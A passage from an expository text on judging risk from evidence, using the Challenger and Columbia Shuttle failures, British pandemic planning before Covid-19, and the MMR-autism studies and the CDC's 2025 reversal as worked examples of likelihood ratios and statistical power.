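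On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that such burns could be at most 0.090 inches deep. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA treated the difference of about 5 per cent as a safety margin and kept flying. But Feynman found that some of the data behind the formula for predicting erosion were twice the values it predicted, and others were half.

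In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. He placed a formal constraint on future launches, then waived it for each of them.

Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned only a third as deep into a ring as the cut that made a test ring fail. Feynman compared this with a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor. He added that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

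Each time a ring burned, NASA had evidence of a problem, because burning should have been impossible. Managers gave too much weight to the crew's safe return, which would usually happen even if the risk was high. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is almost 100 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, and 79 per cent if it is 1 in 100, as engineers estimated. NASA's unbroken record before Challenger therefore favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

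The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of such faults the *normalisation of deviance*. In a chapter in a volume published by NASA (2006), she describes how people analysed the first departure from the design, decided it was tolerable and used that decision as a precedent for accepting the next. The warnings were harder to interpret at the time than they are now. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some faults seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they looked normal. Tight budgets and schedules also made it difficult to ground the Shuttle for a problem it seemed to tolerate.

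In Vaughan's account, engineers as well as managers normalised the damage. Some engineers objected forcefully. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". But that December his colleague Brian Russell, who was helping to look for a solution, wrote a memo asking for the problem to be formally closed, although nobody had solved it. He told the commission that he wrote it "because I was asked to do it".

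NASA did better with the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error found in testing seriously. Feynman saw no sign that standards for the software were gradually slipping.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers by teleconference that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joints. They recommended not launching until the rings were at least 53°F.

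George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not.

The flight records could have helped him, but the participants compared only the flights with ring damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission later included the flights without damage, and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is well under 1 per cent. By leaving out the flights without damage, the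 participants had selected on the outcome, which hid the danger of launching in the cold.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that evening he and his colleagues had been unable to prove that the boosters would fail, though they had tried.

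When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Early the next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, asked what had happened. He learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch, but he understood that Thiokol and Marshall now had "a unanimous position". Four officials with more direct responsibility for the launch, including the launch director, heard nothing about the objection. The engineers' doubts were left out as reports moved up, much as the Southwood Working Party's warning was left out of ministers' statements. The Presidential Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

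The agreement among those four officials was not evidence of how the O-rings would behave in the cold, because they did not know anyone had raised doubts.

### What the engineers' objection was worth

Hardy told the commission that the discussion had been much like those before many earlier flights. Managers had often heard engineers' worries, approved the launch and seen the crew return safely. If engineers worry before most launches, their worry is weak evidence about the risk of the next one.

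He had a point. Suppose engineers raise concerns before every flight that would fail and before half of the others. A concern then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a risk of 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100. A manager who cancelled a launch whenever an engineer was worried would cancel about half of all launches, and few of those cancellations would prevent a disaster.

But the safe flights did not show that the engineers had been wrong to worry. If an engineer correctly puts the risk at 1 in 10, about nine flights in ten will still return safely. Managers who remember only that the flights returned will trust the engineer less after each one.

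Some objections also deserve more weight than others. On 27 January Lund, the contractor's head of engineering, recommended against launching in weather colder than on any previous flight, and a reason was given. Suppose a contractor makes such a recommendation before half of the flights that would fail and one in 50 of those that would not. The likelihood ratio is then 25, which raises a risk of 1 in 100 to about 20 per cent. Lund testified that Marshall had never challenged him in that way before, which suggests that the evening was less routine than Hardy remembered.

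The length of the proposed delay also matters. Earlier that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy feared that a general minimum of 53°F could delay launches until April, which was a reason to examine the rule carefully but not to launch that morning. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing seven lives would have justified waiting a few hours.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. Foam had been hitting Shuttles since the first flight, although the design requirements did not allow it, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

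The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that several of NASA's habits from before Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly. Success had again made NASA less cautious. Johnson's *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012) notes that funding for safety work fluctuated with accidents and periods of success. According to Big Think, a Shuttle survived severe heat shield damage in 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, partly because a steel plate happened to lie underneath.

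In September 2001 a senior NASA official, William Readdy, testified that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. But in the late 1990s NASA had changed how it applied the foam to stop using Freon. Benjamin and colleagues report that the change unexpectedly led to more debris strikes and raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80 per cent.

NASA officials objected to the comparison with Challenger. They argued that even junior employees could now stop a launch by raising a safety concern, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. That was a real improvement, but it could help only if someone was concerned. Vaughan found that engineers had recorded their worries about the O-rings in a series of memos, whereas the history of the foam showed "no worried engineers". An outsider who had learned from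 Challenger to ask engineers as well as managers would probably have heard the same reassurance from both.

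## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

Since 2008 the British government has published a *National Risk Register*, a list of emergencies that could seriously disrupt the country, with estimates of the harm they might do. In the 2017 edition, officials wrote that a new infectious disease other than influenza could kill up to 100 people in Britain. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000. The Southwood Working Party had called the risk from BSE "remote" without giving a number. Because officials gave a number in 2017, it is easier to see where their estimate came from and how wrong it was.

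### How officials scored a risk

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) is a public summary of a classified assessment that the department's Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled. For each danger, a government department described a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a very challenging but plausible version of the event. The register sets out how these scenarios were scored. Experts rated the likelihood of each one over the next five years from 1 to 5, and each step up meant the scenario was roughly ten times as probable. They also rated its impact from 0 to 5 on several scales, including deaths, economic damage and public anxiety, and combined these into one score.

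Officials meant scenarios to illustrate risks, not to predict what would happen. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who had reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, was already uneasy that people would confuse the two. Her concern appears in the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*).

The Department of Health wrote the scenarios for human diseases, using advice from its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens in February 2013. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, recommended that year's assessment to the prime minister. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland then relied on the British assessment or adapted it, so the agreement among the four governments rested on one government's analysis. Scottish officials, for instance, replaced the population figures with Scottish ones but did little separate analysis.

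### Up to 100 deaths

The classified assessments, which the Inquiry later published, gave somewhat different figures from the public register:

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, classified | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016, classified | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2017, public | 20,000 to 750,000 | up to 100 |
| 2019, classified | 820,000 | 200 |

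The public figure for 2017 was below the classified range from the year before. Officials had merged some classified risks into broader categories for the register, which may explain the difference. Or they may have kept the figure of about 100 that they had used in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015).

A reader could easily have taken "up to 100" as an upper limit. The 2014 entry that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released refers to "a maximum of 200 fatalities", which suggests that some officials thought of their own figure that way. The register did warn that the impact of a new disease was hard to forecast until it began to spread.

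Covid-19 killed more than 2,000 times as many people as the 2017 figure for deaths from a new disease, but its toll was well within the range for influenza. The government had recognised that an infection could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but had assumed that only influenza would do so.

The two columns also rested on different assumptions. The influenza figures left out the effect of any government measures to slow the disease, which officials thought too hard to predict. The 2019 figure for other diseases assumed that doctors would identify cases and control the infection. Some of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 therefore came from officials' assumptions about the response rather than their knowledge of the diseases.

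### Why the low figure seemed reasonable

Officials foresaw a new coronavirus. It was the main scenario in the Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2023), the entry for the 2019 assessment, which the Inquiry later made public. They based the scenario on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. SARS spread from China to 26 countries in 2003, infecting about 8,000 people and killing 774, none of them in Britain. MERS, which people catch mainly from camels, appeared in the Middle East in 2012. In 2015 a single traveller brought it to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died.

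Both diseases were far deadlier than Covid-19 for those who caught them, but they were easier to stop. People without symptoms rarely spread SARS, so health workers could find the sick, isolate them and trace their contacts. MERS spread mostly within hospitals and households. The department expected the same pattern in Britain, with cases among travellers, their families and hospital staff.

The containment of SARS and MERS was weak evidence that a third new coronavirus would also be contained. If one in five such viruses caused a pandemic, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that neither of the first two did. The two outbreaks therefore favoured the view that such viruses never cause pandemics over the view that one in five do by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

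The department also based its worst case on the "likely impact" of an outbreak. Even if the next coronavirus would probably behave like MERS, a worst-case scenario should have described one that spread more easily. According to the entry, a wider outbreak was possible, but the estimate of 200 deaths did not allow for one.

As with BSE, the published assessment left out most of the experts' uncertainty. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had called an outbreak like SARS probable, but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. In the 2019 entry, the Department of Health put the likelihood of its scenario at between 0.5 and 5 per cent and rated its confidence in the impact as "low". The public register contained no confidence rating.

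### Ready for flu

Influenza was the only disease in the assessment that could cause a pandemic, so it shaped nearly all of Britain's pandemic planning. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any year and could kill 750,000 people. They had based the 3 per cent on three pandemics in the twentieth century. A similar count for coronaviruses would have given zero, unless one caused the "Russian flu" of 1889, as some scientists suspect.

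The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population might fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of those might die. It said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Officials believed that the plan would also work for respiratory diseases other than flu, a view they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

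A separate programme handled rarer and deadlier infections such as Ebola and MERS. It included contact tracing and isolation, but only for small numbers of patients, and its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Covid-19 spread too widely for this programme, and the influenza strategy contained no serious plan for stopping it.

From 2008 to 2019, successive risk assessments also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for it and received only interim plans from two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Officials had apparently kept repeating the claim without anyone checking it.

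In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness. The foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) called the country's approach to emergencies "world-leading". Hallett responds that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy, which aimed mainly to manage deaths rather than prevent them.

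### Warnings and exercises

Some specialists had warned against relying on the experience of SARS. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, wrote that nobody should assume another outbreak would be controllable. He wanted more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2018 the World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities, and added "Disease X" to represent a dangerous infection not yet discovered.

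In February 2016 British health officials tested their response to MERS in Exercise Alice. The imagined outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had dealt with its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including writing a briefing on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. Nobody took responsibility for the list, and the health department completed neither task. The body representing English local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

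Exercise Alice showed much of what Britain would lack in a coronavirus pandemic. It did not show that such a pandemic was likely, since the organisers had chosen the scenario and stopped it at 50 cases.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part in a simulated influenza pandemic that caused between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, even of influenza, the disease it had prepared for. When Theresa May, the prime minister, discussed pandemic planning with a committee of ministers the following February, nobody mentioned that conclusion. The committee asked officials to consider more radical ways to limit the spread of infection, but the officials left this out of their work plan two months later. The board responsible for the work did not meet for a year from November 2018,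 partly because the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

### From January to March 2020

At the end of December 2019, Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease, at first rated the risk to the British public as very low, and raised the rating to low on 22 January. On 30 January the chief medical officers of the UK's four nations raised it to moderate. They said they did not think the danger to individuals had changed, but that governments should prepare for a wider outbreak.

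The risk rating stayed at moderate for six weeks. On 21 February the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses accepted it. One member, the epidemiologist John Edmunds, disagreed, but he had joined by telephone and a technical fault prevented him from interrupting. He emailed afterwards to say that the rating should be high, because the virus was already spreading in several countries outside China.

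By the end of February, the main scientific advisory group, SAGE, was using a worst case in which 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and 1 per cent of those infected died, which would mean more than 500,000 deaths. This scenario did not strictly contradict the moderate rating, because few people in Britain were infected yet and the danger to any one person that week was small. But a rating of the present danger is a poor guide to how dangerous a quickly spreading disease will become.

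Suppose infections double every three and a half days, 1 per cent of infected people die, and each death comes three weeks after infection. The first death implies that 100 people were infected three weeks earlier. Infections have since doubled six times, to 6,400. Britain announced its first death on 5 March. The chief medical officers raised their assessment of the risk to high on 12 March, when government advisers thought Britain was about four weeks behind Italy. It was probably nearer two, and at that rate infections grow 16-fold in two weeks. On 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home.

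In November 2025 the Inquiry published its second report, on decisions made during the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdowns saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had again relied too much on the UK government to lead, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

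Reassurance within the government made the delay worse. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025), in Civil Service World, reports that the Inquiry blamed "misleading assurances" from the health department and the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. It also reports that Hancock gave the prime minister's office a false impression of how well the department could cope, and that the department's most senior official, Sir Christopher Wormald, did not correct it. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, people at the top were reassured partly because others had not told them about the problems.

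The Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The figure appears in the headline of Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, by barristers who represented bereaved families. The estimate depends on how much people would have reduced their contacts without an order, so it is less certain than a single number implies.

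### Groupthink and the officials' replies

Hallett disagreed with several government departments and witnesses who told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. She reasoned that SARS and MERS had shown that another coronavirus could emerge and might spread further. But she accepted two expert witnesses' view that Britain could not reasonably have been fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus.

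She also found that groupthink had often undermined scientific advice. Advisers did not have enough freedom to dissent, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did too little to challenge it. However, Dame Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including diseases other than influenza in the 2011 strategy, which suggests there may have been few doubts to suppress. Experts throughout the Western world also considered influenza the greatest threat, so a committee with more freedom to disagree might still have reached the same view.

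Sir Oliver Letwin, who oversaw resilience policy as a minister until 2016, said it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists on their own subject, but he thought he should have wondered whether they had "asked the right questions". A minister who knew no virology could still have asked why the worst-case estimate for a new coronavirus was 200 deaths.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, replied that no government can plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, also thought it impossible to have a plan for every disease, but he recommended building general capabilities that would be useful in many emergencies. His recommendation largely answers Hammond's objection, because laboratories that can expand their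 testing are useful whichever virus arrives.

Hancock argued that choosing the wrong virus had been a smaller mistake than planning to cope with a pandemic instead of stopping it. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before Covid-19, so he had a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and Cygnus supports the argument, since Britain was not ready for severe influenza either. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England during the pandemic, "half" agreed. He said officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but they also needed a plan in case they failed.

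The UK government has since accepted much of the criticism. In its reply to the first report, it said it had brought more outside challenge into its risk assessments. In the foreword to its reply to the second report, it acknowledged mistakes and failures, alongside some successes (UK government, 2026).

### Taiwan's judgement

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the outbreak became widely known. In January it sent two specialists to the city, who came back suspecting that the disease was spreading between people. By early February it had barred most visitors from mainland China. It quickly expanded testing, traced contacts and quarantined people who might have been exposed. Seven of Taiwan's more than 23 million people died of Covid-19 in 2020. Many more died in 2022, after most people had had the chance to be vaccinated, but the overall death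 rate remained far below Britain's.

The specialists' visit gave Taiwan some evidence that Britain lacked, but Taiwan had started its checks two weeks before it. When the checks began, both governments knew of only a few dozen cases, and Chinese officials were saying there was no clear sign of spread between people.

The Taiwanese and British governments had different reasons to fear a mistake. SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan and closed a hospital in the capital. Britain's latest scare had been the 2009 swine flu, which was mild and left many stockpiled supplies unused. Hallett thinks that pandemic gave officials a false sense of security. Governments also knew that overreacting could do harm, as the United States had found with its swine flu programme in 1976.

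They also disagreed about whether early action would work. The epidemiologist David Heymann told the Inquiry that East Asian governments believed they could halt a virus if they had the right infrastructure. The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 assumed the opposite. Suppose an epidemic would do 1,000 times as much harm as early controls. A government that expects the controls to halve the harm from an epidemic should introduce them once it thinks an epidemic is more than 0.2 per cent likely. One that expects them to reduce that harm by only 5 per cent should wait until the probability is above 2 per cent. The two governments could therefore agree on the evidence and on how harmful an epidemic would be, and still make opposite decisions.

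British officials had some reason to doubt that Taiwan's methods would work for them. Genetic studies later showed that travellers brought the virus into Britain more than a thousand times, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Checks on flights from Wuhan would therefore not have kept it out. Britain would have needed much wider border controls, along with testing and tracing on a scale it had never tried in an exercise.

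## The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998, doctors at a London hospital suggested that MMR, the routine childhood vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, might be connected with autism. British officials replied that the vaccine was safe. Less than two years earlier, the government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal disease through exposure to BSE. The officials were right this time, but they did not yet have the evidence to show it.

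### Twelve children

Wakefield, Murch and colleagues (1998) suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children*. They described 12 children, 11 of them boys, who had bowel trouble and had lost skills such as speech after developing normally. For eight of the children, parents or doctors connected the change with the MMR injection, given about six days earlier on average. Wakefield suspected that the vaccine inflamed the bowel, which let proteins into the blood that harmed the brain. The *Lancet* published the paper as an "early report", and the team conceded in it that they had not proved a link.

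The team did not compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. *Vaccine Safety* points out that the first signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children receive MMR, so by chance some parents will notice them just after the injection. Suppose 600,000 children a year get the vaccine, one in 1,000 of them is autistic, and half of those first show signs during their second year. About 25 children a year would show their first signs in the month after vaccination, even if the vaccine were harmless. Britain had been using MMR for almost ten years, so a specialist clinic could easily have found eight such families.

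It also matters how the families reached the clinic. It would be surprising for so many parents to blame the vaccine if the 12 children had been the next 12 patients, but if parents came because they already blamed it, the number who did so is no evidence. The paper described a consecutive series. In January 2010 a panel of the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that this was untrue, and the *Lancet* withdrew the paper within days. *Retraction* (2010) identified as false the claims that the children were "consecutively referred" and that the local ethics committee had approved the investigations.

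Wakefield had also received money from a lawyer's office with connections to some of the children, according to *Vaccine Myth-Buster*. Ten of his 12 co-authors had already withdrawn the paper's interpretation in 2004, and he lost his medical licence in 2010. The paper had provided almost no evidence that MMR was harmful, and neither these events nor the retraction showed that it was safe.

### What a parent could know in 1998

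Parents had good reason to discount the official reassurance, because officials wanted to prevent measles from returning and would probably have called the vaccine safe even on weak evidence. But in 1992 the British government had stopped using two brands of MMR because the mumps strain in them caused meningitis in roughly one child in 11,000. Since officials sometimes withdraw a vaccine, their decision to keep one is stronger evidence that it is safe.

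The direct evidence was weak. In Finland, where about 3 million doses of MMR had been given, Heikki Peltola and colleagues had followed up 31 children who developed bowel symptoms after the vaccine. None had become autistic after an average of more than nine years, according to *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* But if 5 per cent of such children became autistic, there would still be a 20 per cent chance of finding none among 31. Doctors also might not have thought to report autism that appeared months later.

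However, a parent could expect better evidence soon. BSE could take years to cause visible harm, but Wakefield's patients had supposedly shown symptoms within days of vaccination. Millions of children had received MMR on recorded dates, and others had not, so researchers could look for a large effect immediately.

In June 1999, Brent Taylor and colleagues published the first large test, which identified 498 autistic children in north London. Diagnoses had been rising for years, but they did not jump among children young enough to have had MMR, which Britain introduced in 1988. Children received their diagnosis at the same age whether they had the vaccine before 18 months, after 18 months or never, as ASAT's *Does the MMR vaccine cause autism* summarises. Loss of skills did not cluster in the months after vaccination either. But parents unusually often first became worried within six months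 of the injection. Taylor and colleagues put this down to parents giving a rounded age of 18 months when they could not remember exactly.

### Statistical power

A study that finds no harm is reassuring only if it would probably have found any harm that existed. A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Suppose researchers follow 500 vaccinated and 500 unvaccinated children, and 1 per cent of unvaccinated children become autistic. If the vaccine raises the risk by half, the researchers should expect five cases among the unvaccinated children and seven or eight among the vaccinated, a difference they would miss about nine times in ten. If the vaccine is harmless, they will correctly report no link about 95 per cent of the time. A report of no link is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely if the vaccine is harmless as if it raises the risk by half,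 however honest and careful the researchers are.

Denmark can provide much better evidence because its national registers cover every resident. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues used them to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children in a group of 537,303 born from 1991 to 1998. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, about 95 per cent of whom had MMR. Doctors had diagnosed autism in 6,517 of them by August 2013. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, birth year, other vaccines, autistic siblings and further risk factors. At any given age, vaccinated children were 0.93 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to receive a diagnosis. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.85 to 1.02.

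Autism runs in families, so the younger siblings of autistic children are an obvious group to check for susceptibility to the vaccine. In 2015 Anjali Jain and colleagues published a study of American insurance records for 95,727 children with older siblings, including 1,929 children whose older sibling was autistic. About 7 per cent of those 1,929 were autistic, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rest. MMR vaccination did not raise the risk in either group.

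The last column below estimates the smallest real increase that each study would have detected four times out of five. It comes from dividing the top of the study's confidence interval by the bottom and raising the result to the power 0.71.

| Study | Children | Relative risk after MMR (95% interval) | Increase it would probably have detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, 1999 (loss of skills within four months) | 498, all autistic | 1.00 (0.52–1.95) | 160% |
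| Madsen, 2002 | 537,303 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) | 54% |
| Jain, 2015 (autistic older sibling, one dose by age two) | 1,929 | 0.76 (0.49–1.18) | 87% |
| Hviid, 2019 | 657,461 | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) | 14% |

In 1999 a parent could be fairly sure that MMR did not triple the risk of a child losing skills soon after vaccination, but not that it had no effect. Twenty years later the uncertainty was far smaller. If chance were the only possible source of error, the 2019 result would be about 200 times as likely with no effect as with a 10 per cent increase in risk, and about a million times as likely as with a 20 per cent increase. But it would be only about twice as likely with no effect as with a 2 per cent increase.

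The likelihood ratio of a million is unreliable because it accounts only for chance, and a study can mislead for other reasons. For example, some parents may notice early signs of autism and put off the vaccine. The unvaccinated group would then contain more autistic children, which could hide a small harm. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that a bias like this would have hidden a 20 per cent increase in autism risk, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than 100. A larger Danish study would not solve this problem, but a study with different weaknesses could.

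### Different kinds of evidence

The University of Waikato's *No link between MMR vaccination and autism* (2019) notes that the two Danish studies covered different children. Neither study relied on parents' memories. But Statens Serum Institut's *No Association between MMR Vaccine and Autism* shows that the same institute took part in both. The studies also used similar registers, so a fault in how Denmark records autism could have affected both.

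Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, because of the mumps strain that Britain had dropped, and gave children separate injections instead. Hideo Honda, Yasuo Shimizu and Michael Rutter studied one district of Yokohama, where about 70 per cent of children born in 1988 had received MMR and none of those born from 1993 onwards had. If the vaccine doubled the risk of autism, its withdrawal should have cut the rate by about 40 per cent, other things being equal. Instead, the rate rose from between 48 and 86 per 10,000 children born in the earlier years to between 97 and 161 per 10,000 born in the later ones.

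Doctors were getting better at recognising autism at the time, which could have hidden a modest fall in cases. The Yokohama record could therefore show only a large effect. But it is strong evidence that MMR did not cause the rise in diagnoses, since the rise continued without the vaccine.

Other researchers tested Wakefield's explanation directly. An Irish laboratory had reported measles virus in the bowels of 75 out of 91 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy* (Hornig, Briese and colleagues, 2008) examined samples from 38 children with bowel trouble, 25 of whom were autistic. Three laboratories, including the Irish one, tested the samples without knowing which child each came from. They found the virus in one autistic child and one of the other children. Although the study was small, it had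 plenty of statistical power, because the earlier result implied that about 20 of the autistic children should test positive.

Wakefield had also described a new kind of autism in which children lost skills. If MMR caused it, such losses should have become more common after the vaccine was introduced. In 2001 Eric Fombonne and Suniti Chakrabarti compared about 100 autistic children from before the introduction with about 100 from after it. The proportion who had lost skills was 18.4 per cent before and 15.6 per cent after. With samples that small, the study could have missed a rise of a few percentage points but not a doubling.

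A jump in British diagnoses after 1988, a relative risk of 1.5 in Denmark, a sharp fall in diagnoses in Yokohama or virus in most of the bowel samples would have called the consensus into question. Any two together would have been very hard to explain unless the vaccine did harm. None of the studies found evidence of harm, and their likely errors had little in common. For example, parents who put off vaccination could distort the Danish comparison but not the laboratory tests for the virus. The studies' likelihood ratios therefore roughly multiply, like those of the five independent judges.

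### The change at the CDC

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) long told parents that there was no link between vaccines and autism. Its website said that studies had shown this, according to Fox News' *HHS Secretary Kennedy backs off Tylenol-autism claim*. In 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC, welcomed a court ruling against families who blamed vaccines for autism. In its *Statement from the Department of Health and Human Services*, HHS said it hoped the ruling would "help reassure parents that vaccines do not cause autism".

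On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page *Autism and Vaccines*, which now describes "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, ordered the change himself. According to POZ, nobody consulted the CDC's specialists in developmental disabilities. The next day, medical and patient groups objected in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) that researchers around the world had studied the question for more than 25 years and found no link between vaccines and autism.

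The official position had reversed without any new study of MMR to prompt it, and the Danish relative risk was still 0.93. Kennedy had blamed autism on vaccines for about twenty years, so he would probably have ordered the change whether or not they caused it. The reversal therefore gives an outsider little reason to change her estimate of the risk.

She should treat the old wording the same way. The CDC now says federal agencies had made the claim "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". If so, they might have made it even if the evidence had been weak. After the wording changed in November 2025, people who had relied on the studies still had their reason to trust MMR, but people who had relied only on the CDC did not.

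### The objections

The new page accepts that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism, "with a high strength of evidence", although its opening suggests a more radical position. Its main argument concerns vaccines that babies receive before their first birthday. That argument has some merit, because in 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, judged the evidence inadequate to decide whether the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine causes autism. Research on MMR alone could not support the blanket claim that vaccines do not cause autism.

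But inadequate evidence doesn't show harm, because no study can rule out every possible effect. An official could truthfully say that harm has "not been ruled out" about a completely harmless vaccine. The page also cites a large Danish study of aluminium, which some vaccines contain but MMR does not. It found no overall increase in developmental disorders, but the CDC picks out a 67 per cent increase in Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, per milligram of aluminium in one group of children. Anyone who checks 40 such comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about two false positives.

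The CDC objects that the MMR studies are retrospective, come largely from countries with different vaccination schedules and neglect susceptible children. The Danish studies did look back at records, but the registers recorded each vaccination when it was given, so a later diagnosis could not change the record. Jain's study used American children. Hviid and colleagues examined children with autistic siblings, children with other risk factors and children who had received different vaccines, and found no consistent increase in autism in any group.

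The evidence rules out a susceptible group large enough to explain much of the rise in autism, but a very small one could still exist. About 1 per cent of the Danish children received an autism diagnosis. If MMR caused autism in one extra child per 1,000, the overall rate would have been about 10 per cent higher, and the study would probably have given a different result. If it caused one extra case per 10,000, the rate would have been only 1 per cent higher, too small a difference for the study to detect.

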